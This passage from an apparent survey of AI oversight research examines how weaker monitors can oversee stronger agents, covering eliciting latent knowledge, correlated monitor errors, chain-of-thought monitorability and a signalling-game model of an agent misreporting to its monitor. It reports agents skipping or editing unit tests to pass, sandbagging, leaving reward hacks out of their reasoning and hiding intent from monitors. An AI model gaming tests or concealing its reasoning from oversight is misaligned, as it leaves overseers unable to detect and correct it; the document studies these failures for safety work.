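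The weaker party may also lack a concept altogether. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal even though the video looks good. The people have no concepts for what the machinery did, but they do have a concept for what they care about, which is whether the diamond is still there.

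The predictor might keep track of what is at every position (*x*, *y*, *z*) instead of using that concept. Christiano and colleagues want a *direct translator*, which would find the diamond's position and convert it into a human category such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". This is hopeful because people could get a correct answer without learning how the machinery works. Similarly, a monitor might not need all of an agent's concepts if someone could translate the consequences of the agent's actions into concepts the monitor already has.

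The translator is hard to train because people can only supply correct answers in situations they understand, and in those situations a *human simulator* does equally well. The simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, whether or not the conclusion is true. The two give different answers only when people would be wrong, which is when the translator is needed. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, since it reproduces their mistakes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

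The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, but they found it plausible that ordinary training would yield an honest translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Still, a developer who tests a translator only on cases that people understand can't tell whether it is an honest translator or a human simulator.

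### Teaching across a mismatch

If mismatch matters, a knowledgeable teacher should do badly with a student who sees the task differently. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, using a game in which a teacher and a student each see the same items arranged on a grid. The teacher has labels for all the items and reveals one labeled example from each class. The student then labels the rest, which simulated students did by copying the label of the nearest example. The researchers lowered alignment by moving items so that the two grids differed, and lowered the teacher's expertise by making some of its labels wrong.

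The researchers ran simulations and then had machine teachers instruct 480 people. Students generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 did about as well as one with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8. For the human students, the researchers varied the error rate afterwards, in their analysis. The pattern was less clear when the classes ran in columns. People seemed not to expect columns, and several labelled the grid in tile-like patterns instead of going by the nearest example.

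Alignment in this game is how far apart the items' positions are on the two grids, so we can't carry over the trade-off between 0.3 and 0.8 to models that read code. The simulated students also never changed their representations, and they had only one lesson, with no questions. But the mechanism is the same as in the example of the three changes, where A taught the strong model to recognise B but failed to teach the weak one.

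In further simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues let teachers choose examples to suit their students' representations. This worked very well for one student, but the benefit fell quickly as the class grew and the students differed more. A developer who replaces a trusted monitor, or runs several at once, might therefore need to choose new examples for each monitor.

The best evidence that teaching can narrow a mismatch comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Strong players normally learn from chess programs by studying their moves and interpreting them in human terms. The researchers wanted concepts that people might not already have, so they looked for them in AlphaZero's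 activations.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a direction *v* in its activations that separates the continuation it prefers from the ones it rejects:

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations for positions in the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, keeps most entries at zero, so *v* contains little that is irrelevant. If the preferred continuation avoids a concept, the inequality is reversed.

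The researchers kept a direction only if they could teach the concept it represented to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves from the later version in positions illustrating that concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

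Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, all without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. There was no comparison group, and answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely in players who already look for such moves routinely.

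Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king weaker, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this one had not seen that the position required both.

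An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards, because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. The researchers suggest that people give more weight to material and the king's safety than AlphaZero does. A weak monitor could similarly know every concept in a change but weigh them wrongly.

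The chess study gives some support to the assumption of comprehension, but its students were among the best players in the world and could generalise from four examples. A trusted model may be much further behind the agent it monitors. The researchers also selected the concepts for being teachable, so their success is weak evidence about the 98% of concepts they excluded.

### Whether models converge as they improve

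Developers would have less to teach if models came to represent the world in similar ways on their own. Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they call the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They reason that the more tasks a model learns, the fewer representations work for all of them. They also reason that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.

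"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the poorer ones varied more. It also compared language models with vision models by giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the pictures.

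Some of this convergence may come from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Many measures give a positive score even to unrelated data when a representation has many dimensions relative to the number of items compared. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by luck.

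To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. More able language models still agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were.

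Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this agreement is very strong. Earlier tests used 1,024 captioned pictures and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, about 1% of the collection. In a collection that small, two models may agree on a neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Language models newer than those in the original study also didn't continue the upward trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

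The interpretation is also in doubt. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still haven't agreed on what the representations are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures of overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. For example, if part of a monitor's activations responds whenever a test disappears, it may represent missing tests or merely files that got shorter. Distinguishing the two requires a case where a test disappears without the file getting shorter, or the reverse.

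Most of this debate concerns pictures and text, and two language models are much easier to align with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of pictures and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in how the models arranged items within a category. This suggests that a monitor and an agent already represent ordinary prose in similar ways. But descriptions of everyday objects are unlikely to expose a capability gap, so the same models might differ much more on a difficult code change.

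The convergence hypothesis predicts that capable models become alike, but developers often choose a trusted monitor because it is less capable. If weaker models represent things in more varied ways, as they did among the 78 vision models, an agent's representations could become less like its monitor's as it improves, even as they become more like those of other strong models. That would count against the assumption of transfer, although none of these studies tested whether this happens.

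### When models make the same mistakes

A monitor that represents tasks exactly as the agent does would have a different weakness, since it might also share the agent's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. They build on a measure called *error consistency*:

*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

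Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose a monitor and an agent each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. By chance, they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they match on 91%, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. A monitor that judges the agent's answers by its own would therefore miss 55% of the agent's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated. The monitor's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

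Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probability each model gives each answer, so two models that make different mistakes no longer count as similar. They then had nine language models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

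Some of that correlation arises because accurate models rightly get higher marks and also tend to resemble the judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.35–0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60–0.65 for the five smaller ones. Trusted monitors are often small, so this bias may affect them more.

The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes overlapped more among the capable ones, even when the models came from different developers. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy, so the finding applies mainly to developers who use a strong model as the monitor. These developers have reason to expect shared mistakes even if the monitor isn't a copy of the agent.

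Goel and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to a weaker overseer. They repeated OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that strong models gained more from a weak model's labels when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Some test questions were answered correctly by the weak model but not by the strong model, even after the strong model was trained on correct labels. Strong models trained on the weak model's labels got 42% of these right, so they had apparently learned something from the weak model that they would otherwise have lacked.

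These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are no longer current. Models can also make similar mistakes without having similar representations. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behaved alike despite internal differences. So a developer doesn't have to choose between a monitor that understands the agent and one that makes different mistakes. Among monitors that can tell changes like B from changes like C, they could choose the one whose errors overlap least with the agent's.

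### Translating a model's internal states

A developer could try to translate the agent's activations into words the monitor can interpret, instead of looking for a monitor that already shares the agent's concepts. Unlike a chain of thought, the translation would not depend on what the agent writes down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, describes several attempts. A simple one, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to earlier layers. A reader may then see "cat" emerge before the model has produced any output.

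Other methods train a language model to do the translating. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a general approach in which researchers use an outside procedure to answer questions about a model's activations, then train an explainer model to give the same answers. The explainer can only be as reliable as the procedure that produced its training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder*, which doesn't need such answers, and tested it on three Claude models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it. The descriptions were readable and informative,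 but they also contained false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training didn't make these claims less frequent.

Both halves of the autoencoder begin as copies of the model they explain, so developers who don't trust that model have some of the same reasons for caution as with untrusted monitoring. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closer to what trusted monitoring needs, because one model explains the activations of others, including models of different families and sizes. A small adapter converts another model's activations into a form that the explaining model can read as if they were words. To cover a new model, the researchers train only a new adapter. On tasks such as retrieving facts and summarising a text, the method did about as well as strong methods in which each model explains itself.

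*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) translates between models without words. It learns a separate conversion for each of a set of vision and language models, mapping all their representations into one common space. This space shows how much structure the models already share, but it can't supply a concept that one of them never had.

Researchers test these translators on tasks whose answers they can check, so success does not show whether a translator is a direct translator or a human simulator. Developers can still check part of a translation in use. If a translation of the agent's activations indicates that the agent loosened a test, a program can check this by running the test on code that should fail. The agent's reason for loosening the test is harder to verify, because the developer has much less to compare the translation with.

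## Reading a stronger model's written reasoning

A developer may not need to translate an agent's activations, because current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. If the coding agent writes that it will drop the test it can't convert, even a weak monitor can understand the sentence. The best evidence so far that a weaker model can oversee a stronger one comes from monitors that read this reasoning.

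Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* why a model's written reasoning might be readable. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever reasoning leads to well-rewarded answers. The most helpful reasoning is therefore likely to be in human language and about the task. The reasoning also makes some actions more likely than others. Once a model has written "let me try to skip some of the unit tests", skipping them is a more natural continuation than a genuine fix.

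OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that a model's answers have to follow rules about helpfulness and harmlessness, but training doesn't penalise what it writes in its reasoning, so it has less incentive to leave things out there.

### GPT-4o as a monitor

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor an agent during training. The agent was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. GPT-4o was weaker at reasoning and programming. The agent had to add features to a codebase until it passed all the unit tests, which check small parts of a program. It found two ways to cheat that worked in almost every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests.

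One monitor read the agent's actions and final output, and the other also read the agent's reasoning. Both used the same model and prompt.

| What GPT-4o read | Detection rate, ending early | Detection rate, skipping tests | Detection rate, both | Share of alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

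The researchers could find both kinds of cheating afterwards by searching the code for particular strings, so the actions contained all the evidence a monitor needed. The monitor that read only the actions still missed 40% of the cases. In Xu's terms, the loss in accuracy came from knowledge or utilisation, and none of it was irreducible. The reasoning helped because it put the same evidence in a form that GPT-4o could use.

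The last column understates how often the alarms were right, because the monitors looked for any kind of cheating and the string search confirmed only two kinds. But cheating was very common at that point in training, and a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use, where cheating is rarer.

The 95% figure probably overstates how much cheating the monitor catches. It covers only two kinds of cheating, both already known, and the monitor itself was the first to notice one of them. If both the monitor and the researchers had overlooked a third kind, it would not appear in the miss rate. The researchers wrote that they had seldom come across cheating in these environments that the monitor didn't flag. GovAI's objection to a similar claim, that people may catch only the obvious cases, applies here too.

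In a further experiment, a less advanced agent could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. This time GPT-4o read only the agent's reasoning. The monitor stayed the same throughout training, but its detection rate rose to nearly 100% because the agent began to cheat more openly.

### Missing and illegible information

Because of results like this, OpenAI treats *monitorability* as a property of both models, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These can be forms of misbehaviour or something harmless, such as whether the agent used a particular hint.

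*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways reasoning can fail to inform a monitor. The relevant information may be missing, which breaks the assumption of evidence, or it may be there in a form the monitor can't understand, which breaks the assumption of comprehension. For example, a monitor that can't read French would learn very little from reasoning in French, even if that reasoning described everything an agent did.

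Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reflects the computation behind a model's answer. Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need complete faithfulness. An agent multiplying two long numbers might not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the calculation. People in conversation likewise leave out shared knowledge because their listeners can fill it in.

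The argument weakens as the capability gap grows, because the two models share less knowledge. A monitor that can fill in 2 × 2 = 4 may not be able to fill in why a particular test is redundant.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the agent, independent of the monitor's abilities, whereas other work treats it as depending on both the agent and the monitor. Treating it as intrinsic makes agents easier to compare, which researchers often do by giving every agent the same monitor. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one frontier model to monitor both Beam and a competing model, GLM-5.3-Flash. But an agent that a frontier model can monitor may be too hard for a weak model to monitor, so a developer who relies on a weak trusted monitor needs scores measured with that monitor.

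### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* used 13 evaluations of three types. In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to recognise that the change affected the answer. In a *process* evaluation, the task has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the monitor predicts a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether code cheats on its tests.

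In the deleted-test example, an outcome-property evaluation would check whether the monitor can tell that the agent deleted the test, and an intervention evaluation would check whether it can tell why, for example because someone had added a comment calling the test unreliable.

The monitor may read only the reasoning, only the actions and answer, or everything the agent wrote. If *d* is its detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate, its score is

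g-mean² = *d*(1 − *f*)

The second factor is the true negative rate, the share of good cases that the monitor lets pass. A monitor that flags a random share *p* of cases scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. The following examples show how the score differs from balanced accuracy.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | g-mean² | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
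| Flags half of all cases at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Flags too readily | 95% | 55% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Makes both errors equally often | 70% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Makes both errors rarely | 90% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the two rates penalises a monitor that does well on one but badly on the other. But like balanced accuracy, the score doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is, so a high score doesn't mean people can rely on the alarms.

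Intervention evaluations need to account for the fact that an agent might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose an agent gives this answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of the 80 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers, although nobody can tell which ones. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a useful monitor should attribute at least this share of the hinted answers to the hint.

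The method can go wrong when the hint has no effect. OpenAI tries each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and by chance a hint with no effect will appear to have a positive one on about half the questions. The monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that didn't exist. In OpenAI's original results, monitorability for sandbagging seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later found that the agent had largely stopped sandbagging, so the score was mostly noise.

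They now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether the hint had an effect and the rest to calculate the score. After this correction, the last part of the training run has too few usable questions for a score. Similarly, Beam's report has no sandbagging score for GLM-5.3-Flash because the researchers couldn't get it to sandbag often enough. Better-behaved models can therefore be harder to evaluate, and a developer who sees a score fall should first check how much misbehaviour there was to detect. OpenAI suggests using neutral tasks in these cases, but doesn't yet know how well they predict real failures.

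### Longer reasoning and smaller agents

OpenAI found that reading agents' reasoning worked much better than reading only their actions and outputs in almost every setting, and that agents were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. The exceptions included Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect flattery of the user in the agent's reasoning, and where monitorability was very low.

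Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read, but the model's size also affects how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in the computation used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Among equally capable models, a smaller one that reasoned at length could be easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its thinking can take place in its activations without appearing in the text.

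A developer could therefore use a smaller agent and let it reason for longer. This takes more computation and may slightly reduce performance, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The finding also suggests that capability alone doesn't determine how readable a model's reasoning is. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Length isn't a reliable guide to how easily reasoning can be monitored, either. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports, as its title indicates, that training a model to reason more briefly doesn't always make it harder to monitor. This makes sense if the training mostly removes repetition, such as restating the task, which gives a monitor little information.

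### More computation for the monitor

The result most relevant to trusted monitoring is that reasoning models were better monitors when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI found this by having a range of models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and varying how much each monitor reasoned before giving its verdict. In a separate test with o4-mini as the agent, monitors improved faster with extra reasoning if they could read the agent's chain of thought.

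A weak monitor can thus make up for some of its weakness by working longer, particularly when it has the agent's reasoning to examine. Chu and Shen's larger Qwen model similarly answered every question about a long manual once it had more room to reason. But larger and more capable models were generally better monitors.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI models. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, for example, both the agent and the monitor were OpenAI models. Models from one company may share habits of language that make each other's reasoning easier to follow. In the basket-matching experiments, pairs of different models did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. A developer whose trusted monitor and agent come from different companies should test that pair directly.

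### Asking the agent afterwards

OpenAI also asked agents follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of the hint or done anything "sketchy". Each agent could still see the original question, its reasoning and its answer, and it produced new reasoning and a reply.

The questions generally made o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking easier to monitor, especially when the models had reasoned little the first time. Asking repeatedly helped more. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw the agent's replies but not its new reasoning. OpenAI infers from this that the models were less forthcoming in their replies to the user than in their reasoning.

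Asking the agent questions partly restores the acceptance phase that a silent reader lacks. If the agent wrote "I'll handle the flaky test separately", the monitor could ask which test it meant and what it did with it. A developer could also save the questions for doubtful cases, so the other cases would need no extra work. But a listener in conversation asks about what she hasn't understood, while OpenAI's researchers used a few questions aimed at the property they were measuring. A trusted monitor would have to notice that "separately" was ambiguous before asking about it, and models often fail to notice when they need to ask.

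The speaker's role also differs. In grounding, a reply is supposed to settle what the speaker meant, but here the monitor learned less from the agent's reply than from text the agent hadn't addressed to it. So even when it can ask questions, the monitor is still partly an overhearer.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read but not judge

In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the agent often openly stated that it meant to cheat, and the monitor had to recognise this. Some oversight requires judging whether an argument is sound, which is much harder. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

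DeepSeek-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, analysed pieces of code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1) then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer, which made its task easier. On 59 new tasks, the jury agreed with human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have agreed with them 53% of the time.

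The jury was too lenient. The researchers repeated the test with two larger models as the analysts, and across all three analysts the jury rejected only four of the 34 analyses that people had marked incorrect. When the researchers told the jury to demand evidence from the code, it accepted almost nothing.

In one case, a program measured a piece of text, set aside enough memory for two copies and then copied the text twice. The model wrote that a hidden end-of-text character would make the measurement too short and the copies would overflow the memory. This is wrong because the copying stops at the same character as the measuring. All three jurors accepted the argument, although they could read both it and the code.

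A capability gap can't explain this, since GPT-5.4 is much stronger than DeepSeek-14B. The material also contained enough information for a person to label it. An expert who saw exactly what the jury saw agreed moderately with the original human labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either the expert or the original labels was about 0.15.

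The test was small, though, and the two people disagreed with each other fairly often. Some of the jury's errors came from choosing "partly correct" too readily. When it only had to judge whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury did slightly better than always giving the more common answer, but the difference could be due to chance.

The study still limits what we can conclude from the 95% in Baker and colleagues' experiment. An agent that knows it is cheating may reveal this in its reasoning, but an agent that mistakenly believes another test covers the same behaviour will argue confidently that the deletion is safe. A monitor can understand every word of that argument and still not know whether it is true. The evidence that understanding the reasoning helps a monitor is therefore stronger for admissions of cheating than for technical mistakes.

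Li and colleagues also found a case where the written reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. They gave models factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. A simple rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and seven analyses of the models' internal activity did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore didn't establish that the written reasoning was faithful.

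For this reason, they want developers to say separately whether a model's reasoning is visible, whether it is faithful and whether a monitor can use it. A developer can test whether a monitor can use the reasoning by comparing a monitor that reads it with one that doesn't, as Baker and colleagues did.

### Whether newer models remain readable

This kind of oversight depends on models continuing to write informative reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues described the ability to monitor that reasoning as an opportunity that may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

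The early signs were good. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that monitorability changed little over two of its large reinforcement learning runs and rose in the first steps. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker examined *controllability*, how well a model can shape its own reasoning when told to. They concluded it was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but proposed tracking it as an early warning.

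In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card called the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI linked the decrease to Astra having more control over its reasoning and being less likely to write down incriminating information.

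In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for more general causes. It found that models can do more without written reasoning after some changes in architecture and when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it called controllability and the ability to do without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability.

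Outside observers disagree about the role of Astra's architecture, which OpenAI reportedly based on a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing each word. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that better pretraining reliably increases what models can do without writing their reasoning down, and that looping can increase it further. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. If looping is what lowers monitorability, a developer could avoid that design, but if the cause is better pretraining, monitorability would tend to fall as models improve.

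Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experiment in which training put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If an unmentioned hack leaves no other clue in the reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% by the end.

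A little training pressure on written reasoning may do less harm. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected the models' monitorability much. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Developers may also be able to reverse some losses of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that rewarding informative reasoning improved monitorability in three models that had become harder to monitor.

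A less monitorable model also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. But suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and monitors caught the same share, or that it misbehaved 100 times and they caught half as many. OpenAI has other evaluations that favour the first explanation, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. The number of flags alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and this is a problem for the assumption of silence.

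OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded instead of about the task, and revised the card to stress that the measure counts only written reasoning. A lower count could therefore mean that the model reasons about grading less often or that it writes less of that reasoning down.

The concern extends beyond one company. In its pre-release tests of frontier models, UK AISI has tracked the properties that make models monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. A weaker trusted monitor is less able to cope if reasoning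 becomes harder to follow.

Written reasoning is only one source of evidence. OpenAI responded to its findings on Astra partly by monitoring more widely and calling for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning. A developer could retest the trusted monitor with each new agent, once with the agent's reasoning and once without. If the difference shrinks because the monitor's score with the reasoning has fallen, the reasoning has become less useful, and the monitor has to rely more on the agent's actions, which is harder for a weak model.

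## Explanations from a model whose aims may differ

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor partly because the agent didn't write it for the monitor. When a developer asks the agent to explain a change, the agent chooses its words for a reader whose verdict matters to it. The acceptance phase of a conversation works because both parties want the listener to understand, but an agent may prefer to hide the deleted test. If the monitor asks whether "converted" covers every test, the agent can falsely answer yes.

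### Messages that cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a receiver can still learn in this situation. In their game, a sender knows something that the receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver can't check the message, and sending it doesn't directly affect either player's payoff.

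Suppose *x* is how safe a code change is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The agent knows *x*, but the monitor has to choose *y*, how much freedom to give the change, without knowing *x*. The developer wants *y* to equal *x*, while the agent wants slightly more freedom, *y* = *x* + *b*. The agent's *bias*, *b*, is 0.05 here. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the chosen *y* and the *y* it wants.

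Exact reports can't last in this game. If the monitor believed them, an agent with a change at 0.40 would report 0.45. If the monitor learned to subtract 0.05, the agent would add 0.10, and so on. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender (here, the agent) in effect reports only which of several intervals *x* lies in.

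We can find the intervals by looking at a cut, *a*, between two of them. An agent exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, or agents near it would switch. The monitor answers each message with the midpoint of its interval. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one has length *M*, the answers are *a* − *L*/2 and *a* + *M*/2. The agent's preferred answer, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

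*a* + *b* = *a* + (*M* − *L*)/4, so *M* = *L* + 4*b*

With a bias of 0.05, each interval is therefore 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1 if their lengths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four don't fit, because even if the first had no length, the others would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. So the agent can send at most three messages that the monitor can usefully tell apart.

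The table repeats the calculation for other biases. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between *y* and *x*.

| Bias | Most messages the monitor can tell apart | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (it learns nothing) | 0.29 |

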